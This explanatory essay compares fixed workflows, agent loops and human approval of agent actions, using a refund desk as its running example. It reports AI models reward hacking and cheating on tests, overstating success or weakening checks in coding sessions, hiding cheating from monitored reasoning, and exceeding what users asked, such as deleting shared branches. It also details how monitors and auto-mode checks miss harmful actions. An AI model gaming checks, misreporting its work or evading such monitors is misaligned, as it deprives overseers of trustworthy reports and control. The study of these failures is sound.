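In METR's tests, o3 received no reward for a high score. METR thinks o3 learned the habit in training, because similar behaviour was rewarded there. If so, the search had ended before METR gave the model its task, and the strategy it found was already in the weights.

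### GPT-5.6 Sol and the results since

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited as cheating. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

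| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest because METR treated the same attempts in different ways. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so the middle estimate's interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, partly based on other test results from OpenAI.

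OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had seen confidential information. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

The next month, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer of their test.

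Rogero cites several other results from 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode test. The coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming test. The reviewer judged that Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs. An AI reviewer can make mistakes, but even half that rate would make the test scores hard to interpret.

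Test results can exaggerate the problem, since tests come with a score to exploit. Transluce, another research group, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where models had overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. That is far below 63%, but a company that runs 10,000 such sessions a month could expect almost 200 severe cases.

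The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except for Claude models. SpecBench found that more capable models reward-hacked less. These tests use different tasks and definitions, so they don't establish a consistent trend in either direction, but they give a buyer good reason to doubt that a more capable model will make up for a flawed score.

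An experiment by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gives more direct evidence that training can cause the problem. They led o3 to believe that people wanted one thing and the grading algorithm would reward another. According to Rogero, the model favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more strongly as training progressed. Developers can try to restrict what training rewards, for example by crediting only short-term results, but they first have to know what their score leaves out.

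### Search versus design

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) argues that search is weakest when people try to understand its result by inspecting it. In search, people write an objective, and a computer tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Flint contrasts this with design, in which people build a thing from parts they understand, arranged so that each part has a simple and accurate description. Search therefore yields a result without the explanation of its parts that design provides.

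Flint uses the term *abstraction layer* for an artefact together with a simple and accurate description of it. An artefact is *comprehensible* if it and its parts have such descriptions, and if it takes only a limited amount of work to see how the parts make up the whole. A car is comprehensible because a mechanic can understand the engine, then the fuel pump, then the valve. A neural network that tells cats from dogs has a simple description of what it does, but nobody could break it down into parts in the same way.

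His main example is sorting lists of whole numbers when lives depend on getting every list right. A programmer could train a network on any number of examples with correct answers, but her tests would only cover lists up to some length, and she couldn't be sure what the network would do with a longer one. With a sorting program, she could check each step and see why it works for a list of any length.

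Search doesn't produce such parts because the score doesn't reward them. Most working programs have a messy internal structure, so a search that rewards only good results will probably find a messy program.

Flint is right that an explanation can cover cases nobody has tested, but having one doesn't make a system trustworthy, as Robodebt's readable rules showed. Descriptions can also be wrong. In notes he kept while writing a small program, Flint assumed that an error code meant he lacked permission, as it normally does, but he found by experimenting that here it meant the project didn't exist yet.

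Search can also produce readable results if people restrict it to readable candidates. AlphaEvolve, for example, returns code. Flint discusses the work of Cynthia Rudin, whose laboratory at Duke University has algorithms that search for the best short list of rules. Rudin argues that this restriction often sacrifices little or no accuracy, because many models fit any finite set of data about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

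One of the rule lists that Flint reproduces predicts an arrest within two years if a person is male and aged 18 to 20. A reader can see that the list uses sex and age, and can object. A large network might base the same prediction on the same facts without anybody noticing. So Flint's contrast holds best for large neural networks and much less well for search in general.

### Explanations after the search

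Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out how a trained network operates. If they could do this reliably, it would matter less that the search produced no explanation of the network.

Flint reviews the work of Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced connections between individual neurons in networks that classify images. They found groups of neurons that detect curves and feed into a circle detector, groups that combine eyes, a snout and fur into a dog's head, and groups that perform simple logical operations such as AND and OR. This is good evidence that the inside of a network can be understood. But Flint judged in 2020 that decomposing a whole network was still a long way off, and these were fairly simple networks that took one image and returned one label.

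Another approach is to approximate the network with a simpler model. Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a kind of branching checklist, would give similar answers. In one test, the tree and the network gave the same answer in 85–90% of cases. If the refund desk used such a tree to explain its network's decisions on 1,000 claims, the tree's answer would differ from the network's on 100 to 150 of them. Those might well be the claims that customers complain about. Even when the answers match, the network may have reached its answer in a different way.

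Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which provides a third kind of explanation. In its 2025 work on o3, METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking in this reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR reviewed the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it described reward hacking. The reasoning was terse and often not in full sentences, but people could follow it.

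A model's written reasoning is more useful than a stand-in model because it can show a plan before the model carries it out. Its usefulness also depends on how the developer trains the model. If training penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating, the search can improve the score by removing the mention while the model still cheats. Rogero cites research in which this happened. METR therefore credited OpenAI, in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for not training against the written reasoning.

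The refund desk could run into the same problem with much simpler software. Suppose the software must give each refused customer a reason, and the manager adds to its score when the customer doesn't appeal. The search will then favour reasons that discourage appeals, whether or not they are the real reasons for the refusal.

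## Fixed workflows and model-directed loops in language-model systems

If the manager of the refund desk buys a language model, the search that set its weights is already over, but she still has to decide how much of each claim the model should handle. Her code could call the model once, to look at a photo, and do the rest itself. Or it could give the model the claim, access to the payment system and a goal, and let it choose every step.

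Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes workflows from agent loops by what directs the steps. In a *workflow*, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, and language models carry out some of them. In an *agent loop*, which the post calls an agent, the model picks a step, sees the result and picks another until it stops. Willison praised this clarity in a post of the same title, saying that most people who talk about "agents" assume everyone shares their definition.

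Either the code or the model can take each of these decisions:

| Decision | Workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| What to do next | The code follows its next line or branch | The model chooses after reading everything so far |
| Which tool to use | The programmer chose one for each step | The model picks from the programmer's list |
| When to ask a person | The code checks a condition, such as a price of $50 or more | The model asks when it judges that it needs help |
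| What to do after a failure | The code follows a rule, such as "retry twice, then call a person" | The model retries, tries something else or gives up |
| When to stop | The code reaches its last line | The model decides, unless it hits a limit on steps or money |

As a workflow, the refund desk might look like this:

```
def handle(claim):
    if claim.days_since_purchase >= 30:
        return refuse(claim)
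    if claim.photo is None:
        return ask_for_photo(claim)
    damage = model("Is this item usable, unusable or unclear?",
                   claim.photo)
    if damage == "unclear" or claim.price >= 50:
        return call_a_person(claim)
    if damage == "usable":
        return pay(claim, share=0.5)
    return pay(claim, share=1.0)
```

As an agent loop, it might look like this:

```
def handle(claim):
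    history = [GOAL, claim]
    for step in range(20):
        action = model(history, tools=[look_up_order, write_to_customer,

pay, refuse, call_a_person])
        if action == "finished":
            return
        history += [action, run(action)]
    call_a_person(claim)
```

The workflow refuses the claim for the gravy boat that spent a month under a Christmas tree, and the claim never reaches the model. In the agent loop, the model can read the customer's explanation and pay him, but it can also pay someone who made up a similar story.

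Even in the second program, the manager chose the five tools, the limit of 20 steps and what happens when the model reaches that limit. Anthropic recommends such limits even for agents that normally stop by themselves.

Many systems fall between the two programs. In one design that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model decides the steps by splitting a job into subtasks, which it gives to other models. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on Hugging Face, describes a mixture that would suit the refund desk, in which a script handles the simple refunds and an agent handles the other conversations. An agent can also have a whole workflow as one of its tools, so that it decides when to start a refund but not how the refund proceeds.

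Anthropic advises starting with the simplest system and adding complexity only when it measurably helps. According to the post, a single well-prepared call to a model is enough for many applications. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the steps. It counts customer support, including refunds, among the natural uses for agents, partly because a company can measure success by the number of cases resolved. For the refund desk, that number would be another proxy score, since a case may also count as resolved when the customer gives up.

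### Nineteen tasks built both ways

A fair comparison of the two arrangements requires keeping the model and tools the same and changing only what chooses the steps. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, using 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health, planning and mathematics. Over about six weeks, each researcher built and tuned systems for one to three tasks. They then tested the systems on questions they had held back.

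The tools included ordinary Python functions and "pseudo-tools", which look like functions but call a language model on one small part of the problem. In the workflow version, a hand-written Python program decided when to call each tool. In the agent-loop version, the model chose among the same tools using ReAct, a method in which it reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. A third version called the model once, without tools. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout.

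The table gives the score for each version, generally the share of correct answers, with the cost per 100 items in brackets.

| Task | Workflow | Agent loop | One plain call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about financial data) | 0.75 ($0.12) | 0.32 ($0.95) | 0.62 ($0.14) |
| MedAgentBench (work in a simulated patient-record system) | 0.87 ($0.64) | 0.69 ($0.65) | 0.00 ($0.22) |
| Date Understanding | 0.84 ($0.28) | 0.93 ($0.99) | 0.52 ($0.10) |
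| Penguins in a Table (looking up facts in a table) | 0.63 ($0.21) | 0.72 ($0.54) | 0.93 ($0.05) |
| τ-bench Retail (customer service) | 0.52 ($4.75) | 0.56 ($7.03) | 0.11 ($3.50) |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 ($0.70) | 0.56 ($1.66) | 0.47 ($0.44) |

The workflow scored higher than the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all of them. But FinQA and a test of tax rules, where the workflow scored 0.50 and the loop 0.15, account for just over half of the total difference in score. On three tasks, including Penguins in a Table, the plain call scored higher than both.

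The loop often failed because the model called a tool incorrectly. It also cost more because the model had to plan as well as do the work. Kumar and colleagues admit that some badly planned experiments with loops cost them hundreds of dollars.

τ-bench Retail is the closest of these tasks to the refund desk, and there the loop was slightly ahead. If those prices applied to 1,000 claims a month, the loop would cost about $23 more than the workflow, which is less than one wrongly paid $30 plate. So a shop this size should care much more about which version makes fewer mistakes, and a difference of 0.04 is too small to settle that.

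The comparison covers only one model, and the people who ran it also tuned the workflows. The agent loop got a default prompt, so it lacked the knowledge of the procedure that was built into the workflow. That knowledge helps a lot even without code to enforce it. When Kumar and colleagues tuned the prompts for the plain call by hand, its average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, the same as the loop's. Without the instructions that suggested a procedure, it reached only 0.50. Part of the workflow's advantage may therefore come from the steps someone had already worked out, and a loop with those steps in its prompt might have closed some of the gap.

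The loop's scores also vary within the paper. On a set of murder mysteries, it scored 0.62 in the main comparison but 0.48 in a later table that is presented as repeating the same result. That difference is larger than the gap between the two averages.

### What companies put into use

Companies seem to prefer workflows too. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents, and 16 of them used a predefined workflow. In one insurance system, the code always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real systems.

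The survey also covered how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. Of the 60 deployed agents for which there was an answer, 68% took at most ten steps and 47% took fewer than five. The refund desk's agent loop, with its limit of 20, would be allowed more steps than most of these agents take.

The teams said they limited their agents' freedom to improve reliability, their biggest development problem. Few had shown that a workflow gave better answers. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct results), and only 39% of the surveyed practitioners compared their agent with software or people doing the same job without an agent. A manager who can't measure accuracy may sensibly choose the more predictable system, but her choice is then poor evidence about which system is more accurate.

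The data comes from April to November 2025, before the strongest current models were released, and from people willing to discuss their systems. It covers many kinds of agents, and programming agents such as Claude Code often ran for longer.

### Agentless and the early coding agents

Researchers first argued about this at length in work on programming. The test they used most was SWE-bench, in which a system receives a description of a real software problem and the project's code, and must change the code to fix the problem. By mid-2024, many groups had built agents that searched the code, edited files and ran tests in whatever order the model chose.

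Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether all this freedom was necessary. Their program always follows the same three stages:

1. **Find the fault.** The model sees a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, with help from a text-matching tool. It then narrows these down to functions and finally to places to edit.
2. **Repair it.** The model writes several candidate changes.
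3. **Check the repairs.** The model writes tests that reproduce the problem. The code runs these and the project's existing tests, ranks the candidates and submits the best.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at $0.70 each. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time, and OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate its models.

Xia and colleagues wrote that agents did worse because models misused complicated tools, got lost among too many possible actions and were bad at noticing their own mistakes. An agent could also take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and an early mistake could spoil everything that followed.

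A small improvement in the model can make a long loop practical. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it gets through ten steps 82% of the time but through 40 steps only 45% of the time. If the chance rises to 99.5%, it gets through 40 steps 82% of the time.

Agents can also recover from some mistakes that Agentless could not. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if none of Agentless's candidate repairs passes the tests, its fixed sequence of steps doesn't include going back to look for the fault elsewhere. A programmer can add that step, but has to anticipate the need for it.

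Letting the model decide when to stop also worked better than one might expect. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early agent using GPT-4 Turbo solved 14.3% of the problems on which it chose to submit an answer, but only 3.1% of those where it reached its spending limit and the software submitted whatever it had. Harder problems probably take longer, so a higher limit wouldn't necessarily have helped.

A year later, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) examined 80 approaches and found that neither the fixed pipeline nor any other architecture was consistently the best. The high scorers varied in design, but most used a proprietary model, most notably Claude 4 Sonnet. Fixed pipelines were still useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) used a simplified version of Agentless, partly because it let the training concentrate on writing the repair.

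Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of the workflow, because two entries may differ in their model, prompts, spending limits and number of allowed steps as well as in whether the code or the model chooses the next step. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the code that surrounds the model in programming agents, avoids benchmark scores for this reason.

### The same comparison with 2026 models

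A robot-navigation test offers a better comparison because it runs the same models both ways. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models follow written directions through simulated buildings. In the agent-loop version, a model could request a picture from a forward-facing camera, move forward, turn left or right, and stop. It had no map, and it decided for itself when to look, move and turn back.

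The comparison systems are two published workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, in which code prescribes how the model perceives, plans and moves. The figures are the percentage of 100 routes that each system completed.

| Model | The two workflows | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 and 54 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 and 69 | 82.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 and 62 | 83 |

Both workflows scored higher than the loop with GPT-5.5, but the loop scored at least 13 points higher than either workflow with the two stronger models. The stronger models also outscored GPT-5.5 within the workflows, but the workflows limited their performance. A human tester completed 94 of the routes using the same controls.

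Zhou and colleagues present this as a comparison of complete systems. The workflows also gave the model different pictures and ways of moving, so the order of the steps may explain only part of the gap. With 100 routes, differences of a few points could be due to chance, including GPT-5.5's small advantage with the workflows.

A second experiment, which changed fewer things at once, replaced the basic moves with a list of destinations suggested by a separately trained program, and each model had to choose from that list. The small model Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5% to 43%, and GPT-5.5 from 46% to 67%. Opus 5.5 barely changed, from 82.3% to 83.7%, and Fable 5.1 fell from 83% to 81%. When Opus could use either the suggested destinations or the basic moves, it reached 85.7% with about 40% fewer calls to the model.

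The restriction helped a weak model by replacing bad choices with reasonable ones. A strong model gained little from the restriction but benefited from the same help when it was optional. In the terms used for partial programs, the restriction loss grows as the search gets better at using the freedom that the restriction removes. A workflow tuned for last year's model may therefore need retesting, even if it still works as well as before.

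Whether a workflow helps also depends on the task. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent workflow designed by a language model, both using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. The single agent won by 48% to 40.5% on questions about long documents and by 38% to 33% on financial documents. After the researchers made the long-document questions harder, the workflow won by 51.6% to 12.3%. They were looking for tasks that a single agent couldn't solve, which partly explains the size of that last gap. But the result shows that an average over easy tasks can hide a case where a workflow helps a lot.

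Navigation also differs from refunds in that a robot that takes a wrong turn can see a wall and go back, while a refund desk that pays a false claim usually gets no such signal. The results for Opus and Fable are a good reason to try an agent loop on old claims, but they don't show that it would handle new claims better than a workflow.

### A model that writes the workflow once

The manager could also use a model to write the workflow and then let ordinary code run it. The model would make many of the decisions, but at design time, so she could read and test them before the first customer arrived.

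Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, built a system of this kind in *Compiled AI* (2026). A person describes the task in a structured file. The system selects tested templates for routine work such as connecting to a database, and a model writes the remaining 20 to 50 lines of code. The system then checks the code for security flaws and for errors in the code itself, runs it on examples, and compares its answers with known correct ones. If the code fails a check, the model tries again with the error messages.

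The test used 400 problems in which a system has to turn a request into the right call to a piece of software. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for, and running it took none. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens each time, so the two approaches use the same number of tokens after about 17 uses (9,600 ÷ 552). At 1,000 uses, the direct calls take 57 times as many tokens. A refund desk with the same token counts and 1,000 claims a month would pass 17 uses on its first day.

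The code also answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the model, and always gave the same output for the same input. It completed 96% of the problems. In the other 16 cases, the accuracy check rejected the code before anyone could use it. A shop can run that check only if it has correct answers, but the refund desk has past decisions by clerks, some of which were wrong.

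Invoices were harder, because they come in many layouts and the scans are often poor. Code with no model calls found only 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. Trooskens and colleagues therefore let the code call a model to read each invoice, with a fixed prompt and a fixed form for the answer. This version found 80.0% of the key fields, the same as calling the model directly, and scored 80.4% on the individual lines of the invoices, against 74.5% for the direct call. It typically took 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3 for the direct call, although retries pushed its average above ten seconds.

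Their example of a medical insurance workflow shows how a reader can find a possible gap in such code by comparing it with its description. A model extracts a few facts from a patient's notes, and the code approves an obesity and diabetes drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and has already tried other treatment without success. The description specifies a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the main program printed beneath it checks a blood-sugar measurement instead. Unless another part of the system checks the BMI, the program could refuse a patient because the model misread 31 as 3.1.

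Kumar and colleagues use a more cautious method called code distillation. They record what a model-based step received and returned, then ask a strong model to write several Python functions to do the same job. The system runs each function on the recorded cases, keeps the best one and sends the cases it failed back to the model for another round.

The function may also *abstain*, in which case the original model handles the item. Suppose the refund desk replaces its photo-and-message reader with code that recognises phrases such as "in pieces" or "small chip". If a customer writes "it looks like a jigsaw", the code should abstain. But if she writes "not a small chip, it's in half" and the code returns "small chip", the claim never reaches the model. The researchers therefore keep a function only if it rarely gives wrong answers on unseen cases.

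When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the functions, 12 pseudo-tools across seven of 13 tasks passed these tests. Kumar and colleagues also had a model write entire workflows for eight tasks. With the human-made tools, these workflows averaged 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the hand-written ones. The largest gain was in trip planning, where the score rose from 0.21 to 0.97 with no model calls at run time. In meeting planning, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.27.

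Another version, in which a model revised both the workflow and a set of model-made tools, averaged 0.76. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best of several rounds and to report its score.

Some of the programs did not use the tools people had given them. These programs were sometimes hundreds of steps long, and solved the problems by matching text patterns and searching through possible answers. Kumar and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, although most of these programs also worked on new questions. A shop that wanted cheaper refunds might be happy with such a program, but even if it scored 0.97, a shop that wanted a procedure its staff could follow would have to reject it.

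### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the boundary between model and code as the main design choice in these systems. A language model learns to predict text. Engineers then surround it with software that turns its output into actions, stores its memory, grants permissions, retries failed steps and decides when to stop. The article calls this boundary the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body. Animal brains have no such boundary because their ability to predict developed as part of controlling a body.

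This separation lets developers log every action, limit the tools and test the software without retraining the model. In the refund desk's agent loop, the manager could make the `pay` function reject any amount over $50. That limit would hold whatever the model decided, while the same limit in the prompt would work only if the model followed it. In METR's tests, o3 went on cheating after being told not to, which is a good reason to put the limit in the function.

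But the model gets information about the situation only through the software, as text or structured data. If the manager's code leaves out the customer's last message, the model can't use it. The article also argues that small changes to prompts, formats or memory can greatly change how a system behaves. A model may therefore look weak in a test because of the software around it, then improve suddenly when somebody fixes it.

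Zhou and colleagues' results support only part of this. Their workflows held strong models back, but when the model directed its own steps, lightweight agent software did about as well as the model suppliers' own products. This suggests that some of today's models are less sensitive to the surrounding software, at least when it leaves the main choices to them.

The article describes two ways to change how much the model decides. Developers can use the model only for advice and leave all action to people and ordinary software, which makes the system easier to control but doesn't stop people from trusting bad advice. Or they can train the model to handle more of the control, including when to retry, what to remember and when to stop. This may make the system more robust, but it gives outsiders fewer places to inspect or restrict the model's behaviour.

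The article predicts a gradual shift towards the second design, because developers increasingly train models on whole sequences of actions and sell them together with the software that runs them. But the survey by Pan and colleagues shows that many companies were still holding their agents to a fixed order in 2025. If the prediction is right, the manager's agent loop could stay the same from year to year while the model took over more of the desk's decisions. After an update from the supplier, the model might start asking for a second photo or stop calling a clerk about doubtful claims, without anyone at the shop changing a line of code.

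## Having a person approve each action

The manager could protect the shop against a change in the model by making the `pay` function wait for a clerk to approve each payment. The model would still work out what to do with each claim. Claude Code originally worked this way by default, showing the user each command and waiting for a yes or no before running it. The system proposes an action and a person decides at run time whether to allow it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and Feng and colleagues call the person in this role an approver.

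### What the clerk needs

A clerk decides a claim only if she is able to judge it and free to refuse it. First, she needs enough time. The desk sends her 400 proposed payments a month, or about 20 each working day. At three minutes each, they take an hour. If she has only ten minutes between other jobs, she can spend 30 seconds on each, which is enough to read the amount and glance at the photo.

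She also needs information that could show her the proposal is wrong. A screen with the words "Pay $30, claim looks genuine" and two buttons gives her only the desk's conclusion. If it also shows the photo, the customer's messages and any earlier claims, she can judge the claim herself, provided she knows enough to do so. Somebody who has never packed a parcel may not be able to tell a plate that broke in the post from one that fell on a kitchen floor.

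Finally, she has to be free to refuse. If the manager judges her by the number of claims she closes, or if approving takes one click and refusing takes a half-page explanation, she will probably approve some claims she doubts. Michigan's investigators approved thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed, so having a person in the process doesn't guarantee that these conditions are met.

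### Automation bias

People often go along with a machine's mistake even when they have everything they need to catch it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't point it out. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

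In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

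The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the gauges or the map showed that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

On average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it wasn't why they did this. Warning the clerk that the desk sometimes makes mistakes therefore probably won't be enough.

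The aid improved the students' overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. If every event matters equally, that is a good reason to use it. But if the events it misses are the serious ones, total harm will increase even though the average improves.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second person made no significant difference, but that person also had arithmetic problems to do, and a colleague with no other work might have helped more. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no significant difference either, nor did telling students they had to check. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce omissions.

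Students in a simulator have little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error among pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Putting the clerk's name on each approval may therefore determine who is blamed without making her more careful.

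Financial incentives don't seem to help much either. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence almost doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

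### One dangerous command

Programming agents may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic then measured how much people miss, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026). The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm.

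Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model allows or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and it allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
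| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone.

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it missed, where their review mattered most. Perhaps the commands that the model classed as harmless also looked harmless to people. The combined figure would be too high if knowing about the check made people less careful, and Skitka's students with an aid were less watchful than those without one.

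Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many are clicking without reading. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were safe. The experiment is more convincing because every tester faced a command that clearly should have been refused.

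The experiment still has serious limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published it in support of a change to the product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. An engineer whose company's customer database was at risk would presumably check each command more carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and people who turned on auto mode may have been doing different work from people who didn't.

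### A second model as the approver

The August announcement does not include the rate at which the check blocks safe actions. A buyer also needs that rate to judge the 89% score in Anthropic's experiment, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless.

Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that when the company ran the check on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of safe actions. A slower second pass then reasons about the blocked actions and lets most of the safe ones through.

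The second pass also lets through some actions that it should stop. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The first pass missed 6.6% of them, and the full check missed 17%, or about nine. The sample is small. The figures also come from the March version of the check, so the 0.4% may not apply to the version that caught 89% in August.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could happen at the refund desk if the manager wrote "please sort out Mrs Hall's claim" and the check treated this as permission to pay her $500.

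The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't lead the check to a bad decision. The clerk at the refund desk lacks this protection if her screen shows a well-written argument for each payment.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation says the second model reviews actions "instead of you".

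If the manager listed this system's decisions, she would have to reassign "run this command" from the user to a model. She would also have to add a design-time decision, because Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what the check should block. Users can edit those rules, but as with the refund desk's threshold, the supplier decides for anyone who doesn't change the defaults.

The change may not have removed much careful human review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission requests bypassed, so for those users the automatic check doesn't replace any human approval. But Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with the check.

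### Approving steps and approving plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for the user to approve it before starting. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

One likely reason is that people understand plans better than individual actions. An accountant who wants to reconcile two ledgers can see that a plan leaves out refunds, but she may have no opinion about a command that searches a folder. There are also fewer plans than actions to approve, so she has more time for each one.

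Rejecting a plan suggests that the user has read it and has an opinion about it, which an approval rate of 97% can't show. But the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch, because nobody planted bad plans and counted how many were rejected. A user may also reject a good plan because she has changed her mind or wants a different format.

Approving a plan leaves the individual steps unchecked. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A plan that said "clean up old branches" would have sounded reasonable.

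The refund desk could have the clerk approve a whole plan, then enforce its limits in code. Suppose a delivery van crashes and the desk proposes to pay all 40 customers whose parcels were in it. The clerk can check that proposal against the courier's report and make one careful decision instead of 40 quick ones. The code should then allow payments only for those 40 orders.

People can defer to a machine on larger choices too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms.

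The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommend what to do with the programme. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. On the method decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

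Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Requiring the clerk at the refund desk to record her own decision before seeing the desk's may therefore help, but she may still change it for no good reason.

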